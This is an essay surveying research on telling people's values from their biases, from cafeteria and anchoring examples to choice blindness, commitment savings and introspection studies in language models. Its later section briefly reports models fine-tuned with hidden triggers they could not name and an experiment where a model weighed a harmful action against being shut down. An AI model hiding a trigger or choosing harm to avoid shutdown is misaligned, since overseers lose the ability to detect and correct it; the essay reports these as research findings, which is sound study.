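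Infante and colleagues expect that if Joe were asked which situation best represents his true self, his answer would depend on where he was at the time. This directly challenges the self-model definition, because a helper that consults Joe at the mirror will class his taste for cake as a bias, while a helper that consults him in the cafeteria may class his worry about his waistline as one. The challenge is weaker for people whose view of themselves is stable across situations. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, for example, wants to be rid of his craving even while he gives in to it, so the timing of the question matters much less.

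*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification in another way. The paper distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together, and argues that a structural account of purification needs no inner rational agent. An economist could then ask which coherent set of preferences best fits Joe without assuming that any part of him has worked them out. This does remove the inner agent, but coherence alone doesn't determine whether Joe prefers cake or fruit, because always taking cake is as coherent as always taking fruit.

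### Leaving some options unranked

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel keep people's choices as the standard of welfare and accept that the standard will have gaps. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", as Infante and colleagues explain. These are features of the situation, such as the position of the cake, that may affect the choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant to welfare. The planner ranks one option above another if the person picks it whatever the ancillary conditions, but does not rank the two if the choice changes with the conditions.

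For the anchoring agent, the displayed number n would be an ancillary condition. The agent will pay up to 30 + ¼n for an object worth 40 to it, and n runs from 0 to 99, so its maximum price varies from 30 to 54.75. A shopping assistant using this method would buy the object for less than 30 and refuse it at more than 54.75. It would have no guidance between those prices, including for the object that costs 45.

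Bernheim and Rangel suggest narrowing the gaps by discarding suspect choices, meaning those made under conditions that impaired the person's ability to attend to information, process it, or carry out a desired course of action. The choice of a customer who misread a complicated tariff is clearly suspect, but the cafeteria case is less clear. Putting the cake at the front draws attention away from the fruit, and putting the fruit at the front does the opposite, so a planner has no obvious reason to discard one choice rather than the other. To judge whether someone was able to carry out a desired course of action, the planner also needs some idea of what the person desires, which is what the planner set out to discover.

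The method needs a normative assumption as well, because someone has to decide which features are ancillary. A planner who classed the nuts in a chocolate bar as ancillary would conclude that people have no preference about them. But the method has an advantage for a cautious helper, because it identifies the cases where the evidence is inconclusive and the helper can leave the decision to the person.

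### People as judges of their own choices

Researchers have also asked people whether their inconsistent choices were mistakes. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) showed survey participants where their choices conflicted with the standard theory of choice under risk and let them reconsider. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people whether they accepted the theory's rules.

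Nielsen and Rehbeck showed 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, six rules for choosing consistently between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Under one rule, transitivity, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C gets A rather than C. Participants decided whether to let each rule choose for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that the decision could affect their pay. About 85% accepted each rule. To check that people weren't just agreeing with everything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as getting C rather than A, and only about 10% accepted those.

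The participants then answered 33 questions about lotteries, many chosen to provoke violations. Finally, they saw each rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict alone.

| Rule | What it requires | Violations | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed the choice to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | The best of three options is also the better of any two that include it | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
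| Transitivity | Preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Consistency | The same choice when the same pair comes up again | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Dominance | Take the lottery with better chances of reaching every prize level | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| Independence | Mixing both lotteries with the same third one changes nothing | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Branch independence | Replacing a part that both lotteries share changes nothing | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
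| All six | | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| All six opposites | | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |

In the few remaining cases, participants changed both, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule. When they resolved a conflict with a standard rule by changing only one, they kept the rule and changed their choices almost four times out of five. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this as evidence that many violations are mistakes by the participants' own standards, though they warn against generalising.

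In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data rule by rule, correcting for the extra influence of participants and rules with many violations. Participants were more likely to change their choices to fit a standard rule than to fit its opposite, but the difference was statistically significant only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the difference for irrelevant alternatives, though it was smaller.

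The missing effect means little for the consistency rule, because participants broke its opposite only seven times, too few for a useful comparison. The result for independence is a more serious problem. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online study of 500 people, participants who had accepted independence changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts, the same rate as for those who had accepted its opposite. Some of the revisions may therefore show a willingness to follow any rule one has already accepted.

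Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd opposites had made the standard rules look better than they were. They left the opposites out, tested four of the rules, and used lotteries that gave people a reason to break them. In one question, a random number from 1 to 100 determines the prize. Both lotteries pay €30 with a probability of 20%, but the first pays €9 with a probability of 42% and the second with a probability of 38%, so dominance favours the first. However, if the number is above 80, the first pays nothing and the second pays €30. Someone might knowingly take the second to avoid regret in that case, and an observer who calls this a mistake has classed the wish to avoid regret as a bias.

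Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the participant later changed the choices and endorsed the rule in the end, and as intentional if the participant kept breaking the rule and did not endorse it in the end. Nearly 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. Of the participants they could classify, about half of the total, 24% never broke a rule, 24% broke rules only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one intentionally. In earlier experiments by Humphrey and Kruse, participants who read arguments against their own choices also often kept those choices.

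The results differ partly because the lotteries differed. A rule can seem obviously right when it is about coloured circles, but less so when following it could mean seeing that the rejected option would have paid €30. A person may sincerely hold both opinions of the rule.

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiments, people who accepted a rule were no less likely to break it than people who didn't. This finding survived the reanalysis, and it is the most awkward one for the self-model definition. Accepting transitivity is part of how people see themselves as choosers, but it apparently did little to guide their choices, which weakens the case for treating it as authoritative. The revisions restore some of that case, since many people sided with the rule once they saw the conflict. A helper would therefore do better to show people their conflicts than to enforce the rules they accept in the abstract.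 It is uncertain how far this applies to drives such as a craving for cigarettes, because the experiments involved small sums and no strong feelings.

### Preferences built from reasons

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, bring similar doubts to AI design. They object to treating preferences as basic, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Suppose a woman has two job offers, one near her ageing parents and one that pays much better. She may have no preference until she works out how to compare family with money, and she may never find a common scale. A reward function scores both jobs on one scale, so a machine that infers one from her behaviour will attribute to her a comparison she hasn't made.

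They propose that an AI system should instead follow normative standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. This would help with the job offers, since a good assistant can describe what each job involves without ranking them for her. But the assistant would still need to tell values from biases. Most people would expect a good assistant not to exploit its user's weaknesses, and to help a smoker who asks for help quitting. To do either, it needs some view of which drives are weaknesses.

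### A person who acts at random

A reader of Armstrong's 2018 scheme for combining contradictory values took this doubt to an extreme by imagining simple John, whose behaviour comes from a random generator that picks among sleeping, collecting flowers and killing cats. John has no values, but no one, including John, knows this. The reader asked whether an observer would notice that John has no values, or would invent some for him as people see patterns in noise.

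A model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as the most common one in the field shows the difficulty. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the choice),

where β measures how rational the person is. Over a long enough period, John does each thing a third of the time. This fits a man who values all three activities equally, whatever his β. It also fits a man with β = 0, who might love flowers and detest killing cats but whose feelings have no effect on what he does. The record can show that John's choices look random, but not which of these men he is, and neither description says that he has no values.

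Armstrong cited his theorem and conceded most of this. He replied that a machine using the assumptions people share would project human traits onto John and probably class him as a "crazy basic human". The reader answered that preferences are only one way of describing people, and compared using them to describing everyone as six feet tall plus some noise.

The self-model definition handles John's case better than this exchange suggests. John may believe that he loves flowers, but the belief has no effect on the random generator. An observer who counts a self-model only if it guides behaviour would disregard John's, and could conclude that he has no values to serve.

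Armstrong's main defence was practical. He wants a goal that people can safely give an AI, and he doesn't mind whether his method extracts a person's preferences or defines them, as long as the result is adequate.

Infante and colleagues would accept a modest version of this. They compare it to an economist studying where unemployed people live in relation to jobs. Some people have two homes and others have none, so the economist assigns each person one location, a little arbitrarily, to make the model work. The economist doesn't claim to have discovered where those people really live. Infante and colleagues call this regularisation, and they don't object to a doctor who regularises a patient's preferences on the same understanding.

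However, if the helper accepts that its account of Joe is a construction rather than a discovery, it can't justify hiding the cake by saying that he never really wanted any. Another construction that gives more weight to his opinions in the cafeteria might be just as adequate. Armstrong's standard of adequacy leaves many ordinary choices of this kind open. Sugden has argued that people who know their choices depend on context may still want those who act for them to respect those choices. If Joe is one of them, the helper shouldn't hide the cake.

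## Whether agents know what drives them

A helper that takes an agent's values from the agent's self-model also takes on the self-model's mistakes. The anchoring agent's self-model could be wrong or incomplete in several ways. The agent might not know that stray numbers affect its offers. It might know that they do but think the effect is trivial. Or it might know the exact size of the effect but have no opinion on whether it is a mistake or a taste. Armstrong's definition relies on that opinion, and an agent can hardly have one about a drive it has never noticed.

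The best-known experiments on self-knowledge test whether people know that a drive exists or how strong it is. They provide much less evidence about whether people would class it as a value or a bias.

### Explaining one's own choices

People readily explain why they like a friend or took a job. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people base such explanations on theories about what usually causes what, rather than on introspection. On their account, the explanations are right when the true cause happens to be noticeable and plausible.

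In one study, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

This study tests whether people know that a drive exists, and the shoppers didn't know. Their worried glances suggest that they would have called choosing by position a mistake, so they might have correctly classed the drive as a bias if they had believed they had it. But if a helper had told them about the drive and asked them to class it, they would have denied having it. The helper would first have had to convince them, perhaps by rearranging the stockings many times and showing them a record of their choices.

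Nisbett and Wilson also describe an unpublished experiment on anchoring. Sixty psychology students guessed how University of Michigan students had behaved, on average, in three experiments. Some of them first learned how one randomly chosen participant had behaved. This information pulled some estimates strongly towards that participant's behaviour and had no effect on others. But the students reported relying on it to the same moderate degree each time, so their reports didn't reflect how much it had influenced them.

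A helper needs to know how strong a bias is to correct for it. Suppose someone offers 50 for an object after seeing the number 80. If this anchor has no effect, the object is worth 50 to them. If it moves their offer a quarter of the way from the object's value to 80, the object is worth 40 to them, and if it moves the offer halfway, the object is worth only 20. So someone who correctly calls anchoring a bias but misjudges its strength will still mislead the helper about what they want.

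People can also mistake an effect for a cause. In another experiment, students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version and cold and autocratic in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, and students in this group said that these features had made them like him less. But the two versions differed in how friendly he was, so it is more likely that disliking him made them find these features irritating. If people construct such explanations from common theories of motivation, a helper that asks them about their motives may mostly learn what people in their culture believe about motives.

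The studies don't show how often people are wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected mistakes. They add that their own predictions of what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Critics later objected to some of the statistical tests, and when they reanalyzed a related experiment, they found evidence that participants did know what had influenced them.

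It is also hard to tell from a group's results what influenced any one member. In a word-association study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to say Tide when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs as a reason, and instead gave explanations such as "My mother used Tide". But about half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway, and for them such explanations may well have been true.

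### Defending a choice one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect when people give false reasons for their choices. The experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, on some trials, asked the participant to explain the choice. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

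Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Even counting what they said later, they detected no more than 26% of the swaps. They explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as the smile of a woman when the one in front of them wasn't smiling. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

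The experiment tests whether the drive a person cites actually influenced their choice, because someone who chose a blonde woman can't have chosen her for her dark hair. It doesn't measure how strong the drive is or whether the person approves of it.

*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a computer-based replication in Singapore in which participants noticed 16.9% of the swaps at the time. Their preferences shifted towards the faces they were told they had chosen, but the shift lasted minutes rather than days or weeks.

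*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) challenges the usual interpretation of these results. The researchers suspected that people notice more swaps than they mention. They ran the task on a computer, showed each swapped picture for five seconds before asking for reasons, and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards they explained the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped trials.

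| Experiment | Swaps per person | Reported at the time | Reported then or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2005 | 3 in 15 | 13% | At most 26% |
| Colour photographs, 2025 | 8 in 30 | 56% | 92% |
| Faces, 2025 | 8 in 30 | 60% | 72% |

In the experiment with colour photographs, ten of the 41 participants never mentioned a swap at the time, yet they later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps. They weren't guessing, since participants wrongly picked out only about 3% of the other trials. Their pupils also widened more for swapped pictures than for genuine ones, even when they had said nothing. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Many of those who spoke up only sometimes had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the software had failed.

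Part of the higher detection rate probably comes from the design. Eight swaps give people more chances to become suspicious than three, and a computer error is easier to believe than a photograph that changes in someone's hand. Only ten of the 41 participants objected to the first swap at the time, although 31 identified it later. The evidence is also weaker for faces, the material used in 2005. Participants later picked out 43% of the swapped faces, and about a quarter of the swaps went unreported both during the experiment and afterwards. Some people may not have noticed them. Still, the low detection rates in the earlier studies don't directly measure how little people know about their choices.

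These findings are more favorable to a self-model than to a helper that relies on what people say. Eight of the ten silent participants admitted giving reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. They knew which picture they preferred, but their explanations would have misled anyone who believed them.

The kind of choice probably matters too. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* makes that claim in its title, and notes that other experiments have found people to have reasonable access to what drives their decisions. Someone who chooses quickly between two strangers' faces has little to remember, while a smoker who has tried to quit four times is much less likely to forget that he wanted a cigarette.

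### Reported weights and fitted weights

People seem to know a good deal about what drives their ordinary choices between options with several features. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked participants to make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size or the quality of its kitchen. Participants then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers compared these reports with weights they estimated separately by fitting models to each person's choices.

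This design tests whether people know how strong a drive is. In the two studies of homes, the average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. For films it was 0.57. About half of the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single feature, which made their weights easy to report. Without those participants, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82.

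Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked for predictions. The scientists' average guess was 0.44. Only three guessed 0.80, and nobody guessed higher. They were more accurate on the harder question of how many participants would correctly report all the shortcuts they had used, such as ignoring everything but one feature. They predicted 36%, and the actual figures for homes were 35% and 36%. Participants would have scored about 17% by guessing.

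The researchers recruited observers to test whether participants had simply inferred their weights from their own choices. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned more money for accurate answers. The participants' correlations were higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This suggests that the participants knew something the observers didn't. It might have been direct awareness of their thinking, though Morris and colleagues can't rule out memories of earlier choices or private theories about themselves.

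This comparison gives the self-model definition only limited support, because the researchers got the correct answers by fitting a model to the choices. A machine could get them the same way without asking anyone. The fitted weights also don't separate values from biases. Someone who places a large weight on a grand entrance hall because he wants to impress his brother-in-law can report that weight perfectly whether or not he is ashamed of it. Morris and colleagues did ask participants which shortcuts a person should use, which is closer to asking for approval or disapproval, but they did not analyse the answers.

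Even accurate reports can leave a helper unsure about trade-offs. In the first study of homes, reported and fitted weights differed by 0.13 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a renter's true weights are 0.75 for size and 0.20 for the kitchen, so size matters 3.75 times as much. If she understates the weight for size by 0.13 and overstates the weight for the kitchen by the same amount, she reports 0.62 and 0.33, and size appears to matter less than twice as much. A helper that trusted her report might wrongly choose a small flat with an excellent kitchen.

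A student thesis on food choices found much less self-knowledge. Farber (2026) asked 471 people to make 27 choices between foods that varied in nine ways and to rank the features by importance. Only 12.9% ranked the feature that had mattered most in their choices first, compared with about 11% expected by chance. But 27 choices may be too few to estimate nine weights for each person, so some of the mismatches may come from errors in the fitted weights. Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because their simulations showed that they needed a large number.

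The shoppers' ignorance about position is compatible with the renters' knowledge of their weights. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and showed them every relevant feature. People may know the weights of the things they deliberately consider while knowing little about influences that bypass deliberation. Armstrong's chocolate example works in roughly this way, since the modeller relays information about the nuts but not about the wheel of fortune. Morris and colleagues suggest using subtle visual cues to shift people's weights and asking whether they can report the change. This would directly test whether self-knowledge extends to influences people never considered.

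### Seeing bias in other people

People often know about a bias but think it affects them less than it affects others. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, including taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, but called them "effects" or "tendencies". The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each one, from 1 to 9, where 5 meant "somewhat". Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

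Students at a selective university might have been right to think that they reason better than most people, so the researchers asked 30 students in the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. These students rated themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85, a smaller gap than in the first survey. The gap was statistically significant for four of the eight individual tendencies. In a third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport also claimed to be less prone to the eight tendencies than the other travellers.

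These surveys measured how strong people believe a drive is in themselves compared with other people. They didn't measure how biased each participant was, so they can't show which individuals were wrong. The students admitted to having the tendencies "somewhat", which suggests they had some self-knowledge. A helper could learn from such people that a bias exists but would probably underestimate it.

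The students did not rate themselves better than their classmates at avoiding procrastination, fear of public speaking or the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take). They rated themselves slightly worse, though the difference could have been chance. Pronin and colleagues had predicted this, because people can notice these failings as they happen or when the consequences arrive. Someone putting off an essay can feel himself doing it, and someone who promised it by September and is still writing in November knows he was too optimistic. A person who judges a plan to be fair because it benefits him may never see comparable evidence of his bias.

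This pattern suggests that the self-model definition will work best when agents have experience of the drives that bias them. The smoker who wants to quit and the student who misses her deadline have plenty. A manager who favours applicants from his own university may have none, and will sincerely say that he is choosing on merit. If the helper believes him, it will learn to treat a degree from that university as a sign of merit.

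Pronin (2007) attributes the blind spot partly to the way people check themselves for bias. They look inward and give a lot of weight to what they find, although bias tends to work outside awareness. In a follow-up to the original surveys, participants who had rated themselves as better than average read how a bias could have affected their ratings. Like the shoppers, they still did not recognise the influence in themselves, and they insisted that their ratings were accurate.

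It is hard to tell how much of this comes from ignorance and how much from vanity. When Pronin and colleagues asked six psychology students to judge the biases for the airport survey, the biases people rarely become aware of also tended to be more embarrassing. Later work has found the same blind spot in children, according to *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022), so it isn't confined to Stanford students.

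### The true self

Another set of experiments tested how people classify other people's drives rather than their own. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe studied which parts of a person observers regard as the "true self". Participants were more likely to say that a change in someone's behaviour revealed his true self if they thought the change was morally good. When the change was politically divisive, liberals and conservatives disagreed about the true self in line with their own values.

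One of their examples is a man called Mark, whose beliefs and feelings about homosexuality conflict. In one version he believes that it is wrong but feels attracted to men. In the other he believes that it is acceptable but has negative feelings about it. Observers tended to see whichever side they agreed with as his true self. If they had simply thought that feelings are more authentic than beliefs, they would have sided with Mark's feelings in both versions.

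Readers of *Huckleberry Finn* may be doing the same when they decide that Huck's loyalty to Jim is the real Huck and that his town imposed his conscience on him. There are other reasons for that verdict, but readers who approve of a drive have a motive to see it as part of who he really is, so their confidence is weaker evidence than it seems. The same applies to researchers who decide which parts of a simulated person's behaviour are biases.

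The results also weaken one of Armstrong's reasons for optimism. He thinks people agree about many biases because they have similar models of themselves and each other. But people who share a morality would also agree about which drives are someone's real values, even if their models of that person's mind were wrong. Anchoring suits Armstrong's argument because liberals and conservatives have no moral reason to disagree about it. Whether people agree about ambition, sexual desire or religious doubt may depend much more on who is judging.

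These experiments don't establish that people class their own drives in the same way, though moral opinions probably play some part. They do for the father who is ashamed of being tender with his son, and Byrnes's account of why some desires feel foreign suggests that they often do. But people have evidence about themselves that observers lack, including how they feel when they give up a drive. The father might notice that he is miserable on days he is stern.

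If moral judgements of this kind shape people's self-models, Armstrong's definition is less neutral than it looks. Asked by a helper which of his drives he regards as really his own, the father would often name the ones he thinks are good.

### Drives installed in language models

Researchers can give a language model something close to a new motive and then test whether it notices, which psychologists can't do with a person. Researchers do this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Because they know what the training rewarded, they can ask the model about it.

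Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), fine-tuned models on examples of a particular behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two gambles, without describing the behaviour. When asked about themselves, the models trained on risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. Models trained to write insecure code likewise stated that their code was insecure. These experiments test whether a model can report that a drive exists.

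The researchers also trained some models to behave unusually only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The models could sometimes tell that they had a trigger, but they couldn't normally name it when asked directly. This would limit a helper that relied on their reports, as it would one that relied on Huck, who knows he is reluctant to betray Jim but gives the wrong reason.

On the strength of a drive, *Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports the experiment closest to the work of Morris and colleagues. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models on decisions that followed randomly generated weights, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet when choosing a flat. They measured the weights the models had learned, then asked the models how heavily they would weigh each feature. The reports were reasonably accurate. Further training made them more accurate, including about decisions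 that the fine-tuning had not shaped.

Random weights help rule out the explanation that Nisbett and Wilson gave for people's reports. A model could learn from human writing what flat-hunters usually want, but it could not work out from this that it had a large, arbitrary weight on natural light. To report the weight correctly, it needed some information about itself. The experiment doesn't show that the model has anything like conscious experience, and Plunkett and colleagues say they use the word "introspection" without implying that it does.

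In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) instead trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models did better than other models given the same data about them, an advantage similar to the one Morris and colleagues' participants had over observers. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too.

But an accurate forecast doesn't tell a helper what an agent wants, even if the agent makes it by looking inward. The online essay *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that language models are better understood as predictors than as systems with a reward function, and it tries to define goals by prediction alone. Under its definition, a goal is something the agent believes is likely and that depends on the agent's own actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal for someone who expects to drink a glass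 of water, but "The sun will rise" is not, because it will happen whatever the person does.

This definition would also count many unwanted consequences as goals. Someone about to start a fourth glass of wine may correctly predict a hangover, and the hangover depends on what he does tonight. The essay describes its definition as incomplete, but the gap it discusses concerns ambitions that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal.

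The experiments from 2024 and 2025 show that a language model can have some accurate information about its own drives. Developers have since replaced the models tested, so the results aren't a good guide to how accurately the newest models understand their own drives.

### Whether a model calls a drive a flaw

None of these experiments asked a model whether the installed drive was one of its values or a flaw. A model can report that its code is insecure without saying whether it would rather write secure code, and it can report that it gives natural light three times the weight of quiet without regarding this as either a taste or an error.

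Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning a model to anchor, moving its bids a quarter of the way towards a stray number in the prompt. They could then ask the model whether the number affects its bids, by how much, and whether it would want a shopping assistant to correct for the effect. Other models could be trained to have an equally strong drive of a different kind, such as paying more for chocolate with nuts, and asked similar questions. If the models said the assistant should correct for the anchoring but not for the taste for nuts, they would be classing the first as a bias and the second as a value, as most people do.

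The answers would still be hard to interpret, because human writing describes anchoring as a bias, and a model trained on that writing could repeat the description without having any view of its own drive. The researchers could reduce the problem by installing a drive that nobody has written about. But then there might be no human verdict to compare the answer with, and the model might have no view of the drive.

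Developers also influence how their models describe themselves. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* cites experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 preferred descriptions of itself as a mechanical process and rejected ones that emphasised its values, while Anthropic's Claude models preferred to describe themselves as agents with coherent intentions. The essay suggests that OpenAI may have trained its models to play down their own agency. If so, GPT-5.2's answers about its values would reveal more about that training than about what drives its behaviour.

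In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic sets out its intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, a self-description it hopes its models will adopt. The document plays an important part in Claude's training, and its listed authors include several Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges in it that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as intended. It hopes Claude can respond to its own flaws as some people respond to theirs, without giving up its deeper values.

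This calls for Claude to have the kind of self-model that Armstrong's definition assumes, in which some drives are marked as values and others as departures from them. But the constitution also specifies which drives are which. Suppose training leaves a model with a tendency to flatter its users, and the model calls this a flaw. That judgement might come from a conflict between flattery and the other things that guide its choices, or the model might only be repeating what it learned from the constitution. People face a milder version of this problem, since parents and teachers teach them which of their drives to be ashamed of. A learned judgement can still count if it has become part of how the agent plans.

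A model's self-description can also change with its instructions. The essay on self-predictors describes an experiment in which a model had to choose between a harmful action and being shut down before it could achieve its assigned goal. Changing the model's stated identity affected its choice about as much as changing the goal did. So a helper asking such a model about its drives would need to know which identity the model had been given, just as a helper asking Joe about cake needs to know whether he is in the cafeteria or in front of the mirror.

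Researchers could ask the model about flattery under several identities to see whether its judgment is stable. A stable judgment could still be a phrase the model has learned to repeat, so they would also have to test whether it flatters less when it can check its own draft.

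## Whether self-binding shows that a drive is a bias

A language model that calls flattery a flaw and then edits it out of its drafts is acting on its own judgement. The agent in Armstrong's most persuasive example does the same. It knows a stray number will sway its offer, so it blocks the number in advance. People also restrict their own later choices. They give their cigarettes to a friend, delete a game before an exam, or put money where they can't easily reach it. Economists call such arrangements commitment devices and have tested several in field experiments.

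The usual example of self-binding is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Unlike Armstrong's agent, he let the influence reach him and restricted only how he could act on it. This is better evidence that an agent opposes a drive than blocking the influence is. Committing to a price before seeing the number is the same kind of restriction.

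### Savings behind a lock

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin designed a savings account with a rural bank in the Philippines (*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, 2006). Clients chose a date or a target sum and could not withdraw their money until they reached it, except in emergencies such as a hospital stay. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so clients earned nothing extra for accepting the restriction. Of the 710 randomly chosen clients who were offered the account, 202 (28.4%) opened one.

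After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in a control group. That was about 81% of what clients had saved before the experiment, but the estimate is imprecise and only weakly significant. Another group received a visit encouraging them to save but was not offered the new account. The offer group saved 288 pesos more than this group, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that the offer led more people to save is firmer. The share of clients whose savings grew was about 10 percentage points higher in the offer group than in the control group, and 6 points higher than in the group that received only encouragement.

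The researchers also checked whether the clients who locked up their money had a self-control problem. Before the offer, they tested clients for present bias by asking them to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and later between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. Women who showed present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open an account. For men, the difference was under 5 points and could easily have been due to chance.

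A woman without present bias might still want such an account, to keep money from her husband or parents. Ashraf and colleagues found that married women were no more likely than single women to open one, but most single women in the Philippines live with their extended families, who may also ask for money. *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a summary from Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that the offer of an account led married women with little bargaining power at home to spend more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances. A woman who locks up money to keep it from her husband may not object to any of her own drives. A helper that took the lock as a sign that she distrusts her own spending would discount wishes she is happy with.

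### Limits on a phone

This explanation is less likely for phone use, because relatives can't spend a person's screen time the way they can spend savings. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes a 2020 experiment in which some participants could set their own daily time limits on apps. Of these, some could override a limit immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some could not override it at all. The experiment involved 1,933 people, according to a later summary, The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026).

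The limits substantially reduced screen time, although nobody had told participants how strict to make them. Using a model of the results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They calculate that figure by comparing what people do with what they would do if they followed their own earlier plans. The estimate depends on the assumption that the plans show what people want, so it can't be evidence for that assumption.

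Many people also say they spend more time on social media than they would prefer, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note in a policy brief that still relies on the 2020 experiment. Social media and smartphone use are among the activities for which people most often report self-control problems. When someone sets a limit and says they scroll too much, a helper has two pieces of evidence that the drive is a bias.

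### Contracts to exercise more and to exercise less

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who chooses commitment?*, tested whether people intend what their commitments seem to imply. They offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a series of choices, one of which would be picked at random to determine the member's payment. One choice was between $80 unconditionally and $80 only if the member visited the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more, so the obvious reason to take it is to make oneself exercise. It was chosen by 49% of members, compared with 64% when the target was 8 visits and 32% when it was 16.

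The researchers then offered members the reverse choice: $80 unconditionally, or $80 only if they went 11 times or fewer. Depending on the target, between 27% and 34% chose the contract to go less. Nearly half of those who took a contract for more visits also took the one for fewer visits at the same target.

These people can't have been using both contracts for self-control. A helper that assumed every commitment shows the restrained drive to be a bias would conclude from the first contract that a member's reluctance to exercise was a bias, and from the second that her enthusiasm for exercise was one too.

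One explanation is that some people choose by mistake. If 5% of people want an option and everyone picks the wrong answer 10% of the time, then 14% will choose it: 4.5% who want it and 9.5% who don't. About two-thirds of the people who chose it would have done so by mistake. Some people also make more mistakes than others, and they would tend to accept both kinds of contract, which fits the finding that members who took one were more likely to take the other.

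Another explanation is social pressure. Members might have accepted a contract for more visits to please the researchers, if they guessed that the researchers wanted them to exercise, but this wouldn't explain why they accepted one for fewer. They may have found it awkward to refuse, or assumed that researchers would only offer something worthwhile. If so, a person can accept a restriction without having any view about the drive it restricts.

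Carrera and colleagues found little sign that confusion or carelessness explained the take-up of "fewer" contracts. Members who expected to go frequently thought they were more likely to meet the "more" targets and less likely to meet the "fewer" ones, so they had understood the difference. Excluding members who failed attention or comprehension checks reduced the take-up of "fewer" contracts only from 31% to 30%. Members who expected to go well over the limit were also nearly as likely as others to accept these contracts, so most were not just agreeing to do what they would have done anyway.

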